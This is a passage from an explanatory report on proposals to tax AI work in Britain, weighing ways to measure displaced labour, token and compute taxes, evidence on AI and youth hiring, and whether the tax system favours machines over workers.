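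One way around the missing workers is to infer human times from how AI performs. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this with a statistical method that also has uses in exam marking. It works out how difficult each task is from which AI models succeed at it, then uses METR's human timings to convert difficulty into hours. The formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(human time) = a + c × difficulty

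Here a and c are constants that come from tasks people have already timed. The method can then estimate times for tasks that people haven't timed. But it would probably do badly on the twenty-second job. Copying figures between spreadsheets takes a person two weeks because there is so much of it, though every step is easy. Because the method estimates length from difficulty, it could give a figure of only an afternoon.

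### Four hard cases

#### Work that nobody would have paid for

A small museum asks an AI agent to transcribe a collection of old letters, a job that would have taken a person 400 hours. The museum could never have afforded to hire someone to do it, so no archivist has lost any work. At the minimum wage, the charge for those hours would be £5,084, and the museum would probably leave the letters untranscribed.

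Work that people would not have done without AI may be common. In METR's February study, one staff member put 3.5 of 8 pieces of programming work in this category, making up about 47 percent of the estimated human time. METR also cited an internal survey in which Anthropic's staff said the same of 27 percent of the work they did with Claude. These groups are small or unusual, but if the share were anywhere near that high in ordinary offices, a charge on every human-equivalent hour would often tax work that had displaced nobody. Exempting such work would create a bigger problem, since any company could say it would never have paid a person to do it.

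#### A draft that somebody has to correct

Suppose a report used to take eight hours, and now AI writes the draft and an employee spends three hours fixing it. Charging for all eight hours would cost the employer £102, although it already pays wages and National Insurance for three of them. Charging only for the five hours saved would cost £64, which seems fairer but rewards the employer for exaggerating how long the corrections took.

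Honest companies may not know the answer either. In *DELIVERED IN AN HOUR, BUT AT WHAT COST?*, a study of health economics consultancy, Srivastava, Swami and Swami complain that most claims about time savings count the hours that junior analysts save but leave out the extra time senior staff spend reviewing. If AI saves a junior five hours but adds two hours to a director's work, the company saves three hours but may save nothing in wages.

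Somebody must also decide how to count drafts that people throw away. METR instructed its estimating model to count rejected work as zero, but the model still tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining.

#### A worker who becomes twice as fast

If a paralegal with an AI assistant does 15 hours' work in a 7.5-hour day, her employer would pay a charge of about £95 a day for the extra 7.5 hours. If the firm has dismissed a second paralegal, the charge works as Radclyffe intends. If it has instead taken on twice as many cases, it pays the same charge although nobody has lost a job.

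The sums could become large. Epoch AI, a research group, used an AI model to estimate how many human hours of work 41 software collaborators got through each day. The share of their working days worth 24 hours or more rose from 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2 percent in the part of the second quarter of 2026 that the data covers. After subtracting a normal 7.5-hour shift, an employer would owe at least £210 for each of those days, and would owe it for some of its most productive staff.

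#### A macro from 1998

Many offices still run macros, short programs inside a spreadsheet that repeat a series of steps. A macro written in 1998 could copy figures between two hundred sheets in 20 seconds and save the same 75 hours as Radclyffe's software. Taxing it would mean taxing ordinary office computing that has gone on for decades.

Exempting software that runs without AI opens a large loophole. A company could have an AI agent write a macro for its monthly data entry instead of having the agent do the work each month. If writing the macro would have taken a programmer four hours, the company would owe £51. The macro would then run every month without AI, and the company would owe no further tax.

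### What counts as a robot

Xavier Oberson, a tax professor at the University of Geneva, has also proposed taxing companies on a notional salary. He took the idea from Switzerland, where homeowners pay tax on the rent their homes could earn. That rent can be estimated because other people rent similar homes nearby. A notional salary can be estimated in the same way only while other companies still pay people to do the job.

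Oberson's tax also needs a rule for which machines count. Spencer Bastani, a Swedish economist, told Transformer that it is hard to say whether a robot replaces labour or simply makes other equipment more productive. In *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (2018), Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer, found it so hard to separate robots from other machines that he thought a tax on robots would amount to a higher corporation tax.

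Varoufakis asked why the farmer should pay income tax for Nexus but not for the harvester, which has displaced far more labour. He also expected manufacturers to respond to a tax on robot sales by building the robot into the harvester, so that nobody could tax one without the other. Software companies can do this more easily than farm suppliers. If a word processor comes with an AI assistant at no extra charge, a tax inspector has to decide how much of the subscription pays for the assistant.

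Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor at Texas A&M University Kingsville, thinks the move from robots that follow fixed instructions to autonomous agents could make it easier to draw the line between taxed and untaxed work. A rule about autonomy would exclude the 1998 macro, and it makes some sense, because an agent that chooses its own steps can take over a wider range of work. But companies could easily avoid the tax by having an employee click "approve" after each step. EA Global AI, which Radclyffe owns, already has people approve every draft, so a strict test might exempt it.

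Some lawyers would solve the problem by making AI systems legal persons. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, expects many technology companies to place autonomous systems inside corporate shells anyway, to limit their liability. This would give the tax office a legal entity to tax, but not a measure of how much work each shell had done, since one could contain a single agent or ten thousand.

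### Layoffs, spending and profits

Instead of counting hours, the government could tax something that companies already record. Kobie objects that companies would then record it differently.

Layoffs caused by AI are hard to count. Employers know whom they have dismissed and why, but they can choose which reason to give. A bank that closes a department after buying AI agents can truthfully say that it is reorganising or cutting costs. Better records of what the agents did would not settle why the department closed. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos make a similar point about consultants, who can measure a client's results more and more precisely without being able to prove that their work caused them.

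An advantage of taxing spending is that invoices already exist. A 10 percent tax on the £100 data-entry job would be £10. Companies could avoid it by buying AI as part of a larger software package, or by hiring a contractor that uses AI and sells completed questionnaires. To tax the contractor's use of AI, the tax office would have to tax its purchases too, but a contractor that ran its own software would have few.

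Bogenschneider has suggested a related measure to a US senator's team. Companies can usually deduct the interest on money they borrow to invest, and he would remove or phase out that deduction when they borrow for AI or robots. The measure would use figures from existing tax returns, but a company with enough cash would not need to borrow, and a company that borrowed could say the loan was for something else.

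Profits are the only one of these bases that needs no definition of a robot. Avi-Yonah thinks raising corporate taxes may be easier if the aim is only to recover lost revenue, and Nedelkoska (2026), in *AI has entered the workforce*, argues in Nature for taxing the profits of technology companies. But companies can shift profits too, and they can claim generous deductions. TechFinitive reported an estimate that Meta paid an effective federal rate of 3.5 percent on $79 billion of US income last year, when the standard rate was 21 percent. A profits tax also does little for Radclyffe's main purpose. A company pays the same rate on an extra pound of profit whether it earned it by replacing clerks or by selling more goods, so the tax gives it no new reason to keep its staff.

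### Computing operations

A government could also tax the computing itself. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic on a number such as 3.27. Data centres perform so many that a tax would apply to billions of billions at a time.

The economist Simon Johnson has called a tax on computing a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that it would slow automation but rejects it as a very bad kind of tax. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that companies increasingly use AI to make other things, so the tax would raise costs throughout production.

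Computing has a more basic fault as a measure of lost work. Data centres also forecast the weather and search for new drugs, and a tax on every operation would treat that work the same as automating a Cardiff office. And if a supplier finds a way to do the data-entry job with half the operations, it pays half the tax, even though the clerk still loses the same 75 hours.

### Tokens

In *Position* (March 2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez called for more research on a token tax, which they presented as a better option than a tax on computing. Most AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. The three Oxford researchers scored seven taxes on whether they depend on how much AI a company uses, how easily the state could audit them, and how much they might discourage innovation. The seven include an automation levy, which is triggered by layoffs, and deduction disallowance, which means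 refusing tax relief on investment in automation.

| Tax | Risk to innovation | Ease of auditing | Depends on usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Low | High | Yes |
| FLOP tax | High | High | Yes |
| Automation levy | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Deduction disallowance | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Payroll tax reform | Medium | High | No |
| Capital gains or wealth tax | Medium | Medium | No |
| Corporation tax | High | High | No |

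The token tax scores highest, but the scores are the researchers' own judgements, and the high mark for auditability is generous. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it used, or secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. It could also hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning, which the customer never sees.

Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the reported tokens against their own logs. If that failed, the cloud companies would apply a standard charge for an average use of each type of model, an approach borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. The researchers concede that the log checks and standard charges are still unsolved problems, so for now every disputed case would need an outside audit. Cloud companies could not check businesses that run AI on their own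 machines, so the researchers suggest an international register of advanced chips to find them.

The main objections come from Dave Friedman, who was responding to the investor Mark Cuban's proposal for a federal charge on each token. According to the summary in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), Friedman objects that a token is an internal accounting unit defined by the companies that would pay the tax. Each provider writes its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A provider that made its tokens twice as long would halve its tax without changing anything a customer could notice.

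The number of tokens needed for the same content also varies by language. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), Mandarin needs two to three times as many as English, and some less common languages need ten to fifteen times as many. Welsh probably needs more than English too, so a public body in Cardiff could pay extra tax for publishing in both languages.

Friedman's other technical objection is that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a million tokens that cost $10 now would cost 5 cents a year later, and a $1 tax on them would be twenty times their price. If the government lowered the tax to keep it at 10 percent of the price, it would collect half a cent. The 200-fold figure probably describes the cost of reaching a fixed standard of performance, because The AI Daily Brief also says token prices are now rising. Even if prices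 fell much more slowly, a fixed charge would be hard to set for more than a year or two.

The US congressman Greg Casar offers a partial answer, an AI tax with an adjustable rate. He points to an American telephone fee that changes every quarter to raise the amount needed. If prices fell 200-fold a year, they would fall nearly fourfold in a quarter, so a fixed tax that began at 10 percent of the price would reach about 38 percent before the next adjustment, which is awkward but manageable. But Casar would set the rate so that the tax creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and the government does not have the count of lost jobs this would require.

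The Oxford researchers avoid both of Friedman's technical objections more simply, by taxing a percentage of the customer's token bill. Longer tokens make no difference if the bill stays the same, and the tax can never grow to twenty times the price. But a percentage tax weakens their argument against taxing computing operations (FLOPs). They say that when a model becomes twice as efficient, a FLOP tax halves while a token tax stays constant, because the model still produces the same number of tokens. A percentage tax stays constant only if the provider keeps the saving. If competition forces the provider to halve its price, the tax halves too.

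The biggest difficulty for Radclyffe's purposes is the exemption for sales between businesses. The researchers want to tax only final consumption, so there would be no tax on a chatbot that one business sells to another. This is partly why they rate the risk to innovation as low. EA Global AI sells to businesses, so no tax would be due on the twenty-second job.

Removing the exemption would not help much. If the supplier used £2 worth of tokens on the job, a 10 percent tax would raise 20p. To recover the £246 of income tax and National Insurance on the clerk's wages, the rate would have to be 12,300 percent. At that rate, a difficult legal question that used £20 worth of tokens and saved a solicitor one hour would cost £2,460 in tax.

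## Whether AI is already reducing jobs and hiring

The government would have little reason to charge for AI work unless AI was reducing employment. Radclyffe told Thomas that many companies using AI were hiring fewer people as a result, though not necessarily cutting staff. British employers are advertising fewer jobs than they did four years ago, but it is much harder to show that AI is the main reason, or that fewer people in the country are in work because of it.

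### From an automated task to a lost job

Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks who each spend 30 percent of the week filling in forms, and it buys software that does all of the form-filling. The software now does the work of 30 full-time clerks. The insurer may still employ all 100 if it has a backlog of claims or wants to answer the phone faster.

If 12 of an insurer's 100 clerks leave in an ordinary year and it replaces only four, eight vacancies never appear and the department shrinks to 92 without layoffs. An insurer that wanted to cut staff faster might dismiss 30 people at once, but even then total employment in the country falls only if those people, or others in their place, do not find work elsewhere.

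Job adverts can also fall without any loss of jobs. If clerks become nervous about the job market and six leave instead of 12, the insurer posts half as many adverts and still employs 100 people. Much of the British evidence is based on the number of adverts, so it can overstate job losses.

Researchers usually begin with an exposure score, which estimates only how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, built one for Britain by having AI models rate tasks and linking the ratings to what workers said they did in national surveys. London Datastore's *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* reports that AI has so far mainly changed tasks within existing roles, with limited evidence of changes in headcount.

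### What has happened to British jobs

In April 2026, according to Pound Sterling Live, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that the number of employees on company payrolls had fallen by 74,000 over the year. That is about a quarter of one percent of the roughly 30 million people on payrolls. Vacancies had fallen by 65,000, or about 8 percent, to 711,000, the lowest since 2021.

This fits Radclyffe's description of companies that hire less but do not cut staff. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the same pattern in November, according to Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026). Young people make up about 40 percent of the unemployed. Lombardelli warned that the youth jobs crisis could leave "lasting scars", according to Norman's *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving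 'lasting scars'* (2026).

In the Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2025), which draws on the Bank's conversations with companies, more firms reported that they were not replacing staff who left and were looking for efficiency gains instead. Those gains could come from software or from asking the remaining staff to do more.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley found that AI had caused net job losses of 8 percent in Britain over 12 months, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional just got more*. That figure can only describe a narrower group of companies, not Britain as a whole, because 8 percent of all jobs in the country would be about 2.4 million, more than thirty times the fall in payrolls that the ONS recorded.

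#### Job adverts by occupation

In *Canaries in the column?*, Schlicht (2026), who works in the Bank of England's data division, combined several scores for exposure to AI and compared them with online job adverts in 26 broad occupational groups. Adverts fell by 15 percent in the most exposed third of the groups, 10 percent in the middle third and 6 percent in the least exposed third. Adverts for administrative jobs, the kind Radclyffe's software does, fell by 22 percent, and those for customer service jobs fell by 23 percent.

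The correlation between exposure and advert growth was −0.70, where −1 would mean that ranking occupations by exposure exactly reversed their ranking by growth. This is strong for labour market data, but it covers only 26 groups. The adverts series also began in 2018, so 2019 is the only pre-pandemic year for which growth can be measured and compared with the years since 2023. The relationship disappeared when Schlicht compared whole industries, probably because one industry can include both accountants and building maintenance staff.

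Even the jobs least exposed to AI lost 6 percent of their adverts. If the most exposed jobs would have lost the same share without AI, then AI could account for at most nine of the 15 percentage points they lost, and only if no other difference between the two groups explains the gap.

The timing is also inconclusive. British vacancies peaked in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and have nearly halved since, so the fall began before many employers could have been using AI. Schlicht's figures are averages for 2023 to early 2026, so they cannot show whether jobs exposed to AI fell further behind as the technology improved.

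#### Companies with exposed staff

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, studied companies as well as occupations, using millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He gave each company an exposure score by averaging the scores of its employees' occupations, then compared more and less exposed companies before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two groups followed similar trends before the release and gradually diverged afterwards.

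According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), companies highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5 percent on average, and junior positions by 5.8 percent. They became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. In highly exposed occupations, postings fell by 23.4 percent and advertised salaries by £2,951, or 6.3 percent.

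This is the strongest British evidence of a change beyond job adverts, because it includes a fall in the number of people employed. A company with 1,000 staff would have about 45 fewer. But LinkedIn profiles cover professionals better than clerks, many of whom have no profile or rarely update one. People who leave a company may also take months to update their profiles.

Klein Teeselink found that employment fell by 9.6 percent in high-paying companies and hardly at all in low-paying ones, and that postings for high-salary occupations fell by 34.2 percent. If this is right, a charge set at the minimum wage would be weakest for the jobs most affected. Schlicht's figures for administration and customer service suggest that lower-paid office work is also affected. Both results can be true, because Schlicht counted adverts across broad occupations and did not test whether pay made a difference.

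Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found a smaller effect when they analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations with many exposed tasks, such as basic administration and data entry, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The British figure for highly exposed occupations is almost four times as large. Differences in method may explain some of that gap, but British employers have the same AI models as employers elsewhere, so its size also suggests that something else is wrong with hiring in Britain.

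### Payroll records from other countries

Payroll records are better evidence than job adverts or online profiles because they show whether an employer paid someone. The best-known payroll study, Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026.

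They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. After November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. The study's main result is that 19 percent gap between the groups, which is how far employment of young people in exposed jobs is below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

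Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline in more exposed work. The 19 percent figure therefore does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

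They did find strong support for Radclyffe's remark about hiring. Employers took on fewer young people in exposed jobs, but the rate at which young people left those jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. If companies had been dismissing young staff to replace them with software, that rate should have risen. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that tentatively suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

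The type of AI use also seems to matter. The researchers used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mostly have its Claude models do tasks for them or help them with tasks. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. For workers over 40, employment grew faster in occupations where Claude mostly helps. A general slump is a weak explanation for this difference, because there is no obvious reason its effects would depend on how people use a chatbot.

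#### Studies with smaller effects

In *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. But fewer contracts are ending, and companies that report heavy use of AI do not employ significantly fewer people than other companies. This is like the insurer that advertises fewer jobs because its clerks have stopped leaving, but stays the same size.

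Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found even smaller effects in Denmark, close to zero, when they linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. This is good evidence that chatbots did not quickly make existing workers redundant. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before most offices had AI agents that could complete a long job on their own. The main result also concerns people who already had jobs, so it could hold even if graduates were finding fewer openings.

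*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 American workers that YouGov carried out in the summer of 2026 for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent said AI had helped them win a promotion. Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. The survey may also miss some of AI's effects, because graduates cannot report losing jobs that employers never advertised, and dismissed clerks may never learn whether software was the reason.

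### Other reasons for the slowdown

Most of these studies compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. This cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a fall in consumer spending that makes every employer cautious. But several causes other than AI might have affected the exposed occupations more, and the comparison doesn't rule those out.

The rise in employer National Insurance in April 2025 probably helps to explain why hiring is weak across Britain, but it does little to explain why jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others. On current pay, it added about £800 a year to the cost of a full-time worker on the National Living Wage, or 3.2 percent of the wage. For someone on £60,000, it added about £1,230, or 2 percent. Because the increase was proportionally larger for low-paid workers, it should have done the most damage in shops, care homes and kitchens,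 where exposure to AI is low. Klein Teeselink found instead that high-paying companies shrank while low-paying ones were almost unaffected. The tax rise also came more than two years after exposed and less exposed companies began to diverge.

Over-hiring is a harder explanation to dismiss. Software, finance and professional firms were among those that recruited most heavily after the pandemic, and they are also in the industries most exposed to AI. In Schlicht's figures, highly exposed occupations account for 84 percent of employment in finance, 81 percent in information and communications, and 63 percent in professional services. If those companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, they would have stopped recruiting in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

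Klein Teeselink's design cannot rule this out. His data begin in 2021, so his whole "before" period falls in the boom. Exposed and less exposed companies grew similarly in those two years, but that does not show they would have declined similarly afterward.

Rising interest rates began to put financial pressure on companies at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and remote working may have made it more expensive to train juniors. The Stanford researchers had enough data to test both explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much slower young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each factor.

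| Factor allowed for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three together | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the result, which supports the same researchers' argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). Remote working explains a little of the gap, and education explains about half. After controlling for all three, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points to slightly below zero, so the data no longer clearly show that exposure matters.

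How much this weakens the Stanford result depends on why education matters. AI is good at the written, codified knowledge that universities teach, so removing the effect of education may remove part of the effect of AI. Alternatively, employers may have lost interest in graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, which supports AI as the cause, but they do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

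Their data have other weaknesses. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The ADP sample has few very small firms and a larger share of exposed jobs than the American economy. The gap is also smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about an earlier version of the paper, called its diagnosis flawed. They accepted that young people in these fields were struggling but did not think AI was the most plausible reason.

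Young people also suffer first in most downturns, because they are looking for a first job when companies stop recruiting. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, says that AI probably amplifies this pattern and is not its only cause. That seems the fairest reading of the British evidence. Schlicht also thought it premature to say how much of the fall in vacancies was due to AI.

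AI may also have reduced hiring without taking over the work. Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that his findings "could all just reflect uncertainty". A company unsure whether it will need junior analysts in three years may not hire any now, even if its software cannot yet replace them.

Radclyffe's proposal would put little direct pressure on companies that freeze recruitment while they wait to see what AI can do. These companies have bought few machine hours, so they would owe almost nothing under his charge on human-equivalent hours. The charge could still affect their plans by making future AI more expensive, but only if they expected it to last.

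More data will help, though British economic conditions keep changing. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in November, noted signs that the labour market was stabilising. At its November meeting, the Bank also raised its main interest rate to 4 percent because of higher energy prices. If hiring weakens again in 2027, higher borrowing and energy costs will be possible explanations alongside AI.

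### Whether each bill costs one job

When Radclyffe said that each monthly bill is a job gone from the economy, he treated an automated task as a lost job. He described large companies with whole departments that receive data requests and "just churn through" a list of them. His remark is plausible for those departments, whose staff have no other duties to fill the time they save, but much less so for an office manager who fills in a questionnaire twice a month.

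By contrast, Oliver Conger, the manufacturer who thought it was too early for a tax, said in the same BBC report that some staff whose work his company had automated had trained for other jobs there. The company, British Rototherm, makes industrial sensors near Port Talbot and sells them in about 90 countries. Conger said its productivity had risen by more than 20 percent in two years. He calls its AI software "AI employees", but said the aim was to change roles, not to replace people.

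If productivity rises 20 percent, a company with 100 workers can keep them all and produce 20 percent more, or produce the same amount with about 83. Which it does depends mainly on whether it can sell the extra output. A manufacturer with customers in 90 countries has a good chance of doing so.

Klein Teeselink gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten reports a year at $10,000 each. If AI halves the time each report takes, competition may halve the price to $5,000. With 15 buyers at that price, the researcher earns $75,000 and works three-quarters of the old hours. With 25 buyers, the income rises to $125,000 and the work takes more hours than before, so there may be enough work for a second researcher. He points to the car industry, where assembly lines made each worker far more productive, yet employment grew because ordinary people could now afford cars.

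Demand for form-filling is less likely to grow than demand for cars. A company answers a due diligence questionnaire because an investor sent one, and it will not ask for more because they have become easier to answer. Investors might send longer questionnaires if they know software fills them in, but software would answer the extra questions too. Tenders are more likely to create work, since a company that can bid for three times as many contracts may win more of them and need people to do the work. Radclyffe's bills therefore probably lead to more job losses when they are for compliance forms than when they are for bids.

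Conger's account does not contradict Radclyffe on hiring. When a factory moves a worker whose job has gone into another post, it avoids a layoff, but outsiders can no longer apply for that post. Conger did not say whether his company was recruiting more or fewer people than before. Like Radclyffe, he is one managing director describing his own business.

### Out of work for the rest of their lives

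Nobody can yet test Radclyffe's warning that some people may never work again. ChatGPT is only four years old, and someone who lost a job to AI in 2024 has had at most two years to find another. Researchers would also have to know who lost a job to AI, and the survey evidence shows that many of these people may not know that AI was the cause.

Earlier mass layoffs give some idea of what could happen. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank in the 1980s. Years later they still earned about 25 percent less than if they had kept those jobs. The study covered only people who went on earning something, so it does not measure how many never returned to work.

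Radclyffe told Thomas that south Wales risked repeating its painful industrial transitions. About 20,000 people worked in the south Wales coalfield when the miners' strike began in 1984. Ten years later British Coal closed Tower Colliery, its last deep mine there. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill, who studied the British coalfields in the 1990s, found that many former miners did not show up in the unemployment figures. They had moved on to sickness benefits or stopped looking for work, and some never worked again.

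The comparison with pit closures is weaker for Cardiff's office workers. A pit was often the main employer in its valley, and when it closed, the shops and clubs that depended on miners' wages suffered too. Cardiff has banks, insurers, universities, hospitals and government offices, which are unlikely all to cut the same jobs in the same year. At the 2021 census, about 9 percent of workers in England and Wales had administrative or secretarial jobs. Suppose a city with 100,000 workers has the same share, 12 percent of its clerks leave each year, and employers leave 22 percent of the vacated posts unfilled, matching the fall in adverts. The city would lose about 240 administrative posts a year. That would be a serious loss over a decade, but a single pit closure could take several hundred jobs from one village in a few months.

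The people affected are different too. Pit closures ended the careers of men in their forties and fifties whose skills few other employers wanted. In the Stanford data, experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept pace with everyone else, and the gap appears among people aged 22 to 25. A graduate who cannot find a first office job may suffer for years, as Lombardelli warned, but has four decades to train for something else.

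Office workers could be worse off than the miners in one respect. A miner who was willing to move could look for work in a growing industry. A clerk can take the same skills to any employer in the country, but if AI does the same tasks everywhere, changing employers or cities will not help much. The evidence so far does not show this happening to experienced staff. If it did, Radclyffe's comparison would be much stronger.

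Radclyffe's forecast that outlying cities would suffer more than London is also open to doubt. The industries with the most exposed staff are finance, technology and professional services, which cluster in London, and Klein Teeselink found the steepest falls in high-paying companies. London may lose more office jobs than Cardiff and still recover sooner, because it has more employers for people to move to.

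A government that waits for unemployment to rise before it acts could miss job losses. Many of the coalfield miners who never worked again were not counted as unemployed, and a graduate who gives up looking for office work and stays at home would not be counted either.

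## Whether the tax system favours machines over workers

Radclyffe's remark about a level playing field rests on the argument that the state taxes the wages a company pays but collects less tax, or none, when the company buys AI to do the same work. On this argument, some companies automate work that a person could do just as well, purely to save tax, and the state loses the revenue it collected on the wage. Most British employers do pay a tax on wages that they do not pay on software. But the tax is small compared with the price difference between a clerk and a program, and for a bank or an insurer the tax system can favour the worker.

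### What a neutral tax would do

Tax neutrality is the principle that tax should not influence a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) describes a neutral system as one that taxes both options equally.

Suppose a clerk earns £35,000 and an AI service that does identical work costs £37,000. Without tax, the employer would keep the clerk. But employer National Insurance adds £4,500, raising the clerk's cost to £39,500, so the employer saves £2,500 by switching to the AI service. The country then spends £2,000 more than it needs to on the same work.

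The tax system changes the employer's choice only when the AI costs between £35,000 and £39,500. Below that range the software would be cheaper even without the tax system's help, and above it the clerk is still cheaper. Counting the clerk's own income tax and National Insurance widens the range. The clerk takes home £28,720 and might accept that as a salary if it were untaxed, so the tax system could be changing the choice at any price from £28,720 to £39,500. But the supplier in the earlier examples, which charges £100 for two weeks' work, would charge about £2,600 for a year. At that price the employer would automate under any neutral tax.

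### A worker and an AI subscription that cost the same

The table compares this clerk with AI subscriptions that cost the employer the same £39,500, using the 2026–27 rates from *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. It includes an insurer because VAT affects insurers differently from most companies.

| | Clerk | AI, bought by a company that reclaims VAT | AI, bought by an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
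| Salary or price before tax | £35,000 | £39,500 | £32,917 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £4,500 | £0 | £0 |
| VAT the buyer cannot reclaim | £0 | £0 | £6,583 |
| Cost to the employer | £39,500 | £39,500 | £39,500 |
| Corporation tax saved by deducting the cost | £9,875 | £9,875 | £9,875 |
| Income tax and employee's National Insurance | £6,280 | £0 | £0 |
| Left for the clerk or supplier | £28,720 | £39,500 | £32,917 |

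Companies deduct both wages and subscriptions from their taxable profits, so the deduction favours neither. The main rate of corporation tax stayed at 25 percent in April 2026, according to Hawsons' *Autumn Budget Summary 2025* (2025). At that rate, spending £39,500 on either cuts the company's tax bill by £9,875.

Progress' *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* argues that the tax system strongly favours AI over workers. It compares 20 percent VAT on an AI agent with an average "tax wedge" of 31.4 percent on a worker in 2025. The wedge is the share of an employer's total cost that goes on income tax and on employer and employee National Insurance. But most companies reclaim the VAT on what they buy, so they bear no tax on the AI and the gap is wider than Progress suggests.

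Most insurance and banking services are exempt from VAT, so insurers and banks cannot reclaim much of the VAT they pay. For an insurer, VAT adds 20 percent to the price of AI, while employer National Insurance adds about 13 percent to the clerk's salary. An AI service priced at £34,000 is cheaper than the clerk before tax, but it would cost the insurer £40,800 with VAT, so the insurer would keep the clerk. In much of the finance industry, the taxes on the employer therefore already favour the worker. Finance is the industry where Schlicht found the largest share of staff in jobs highly exposed to AI.

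Young workers are another exception. Employers pay no National Insurance on the first £50,270 of pay for workers under 21 or apprentices under 25, so a 20-year-old office junior on less than that adds no more payroll tax than a chatbot. For workers who aren't apprentices, the relief ends at 21, just before the ages of 22 to 25, which had the sharpest fall in jobs exposed to AI in the American payroll data.

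The bottom row of the table overstates the supplier's advantage, because the supplier pays tax too. Suppose a British supplier spends £15,000 of its £39,500 on staff, makes £10,000 in profit and spends the rest on computing. At the rates above, the state would collect about £4,100 from the staff's pay and £2,500 from the profit. It would then be about £4,200 worse off than if the company had employed the clerk, rather than £10,780. A supplier with its staff and profits abroad would contribute much less.

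### Writing off machines

Some companies buy servers or robots instead of subscribing to a service. Since April 2023, British companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of most new machinery from their profits in the year they buy it. This relief, called full expensing, treats machines the same way as wages, which companies have always deducted immediately.

Deducting a machine's full cost up front reduces the tax on investment to very little. If a machine costs £100,000 and brings in £110,000 a year later, the deduction saves £25,000 in tax, so the company puts in £75,000 of its own money. It then pays 25 percent tax on the £110,000 and keeps £82,500. That is a 10 percent return, the same as it would have earned without any tax.

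Borrowing can turn this into a small subsidy, because the company also deducts the interest. If it borrows at 8 percent, the loan costs 6 percent after tax, so a machine that earns 7 percent becomes worth buying. Companies can also deduct interest on money they borrow to pay wages, but they rarely take out long-term loans to cover payroll.

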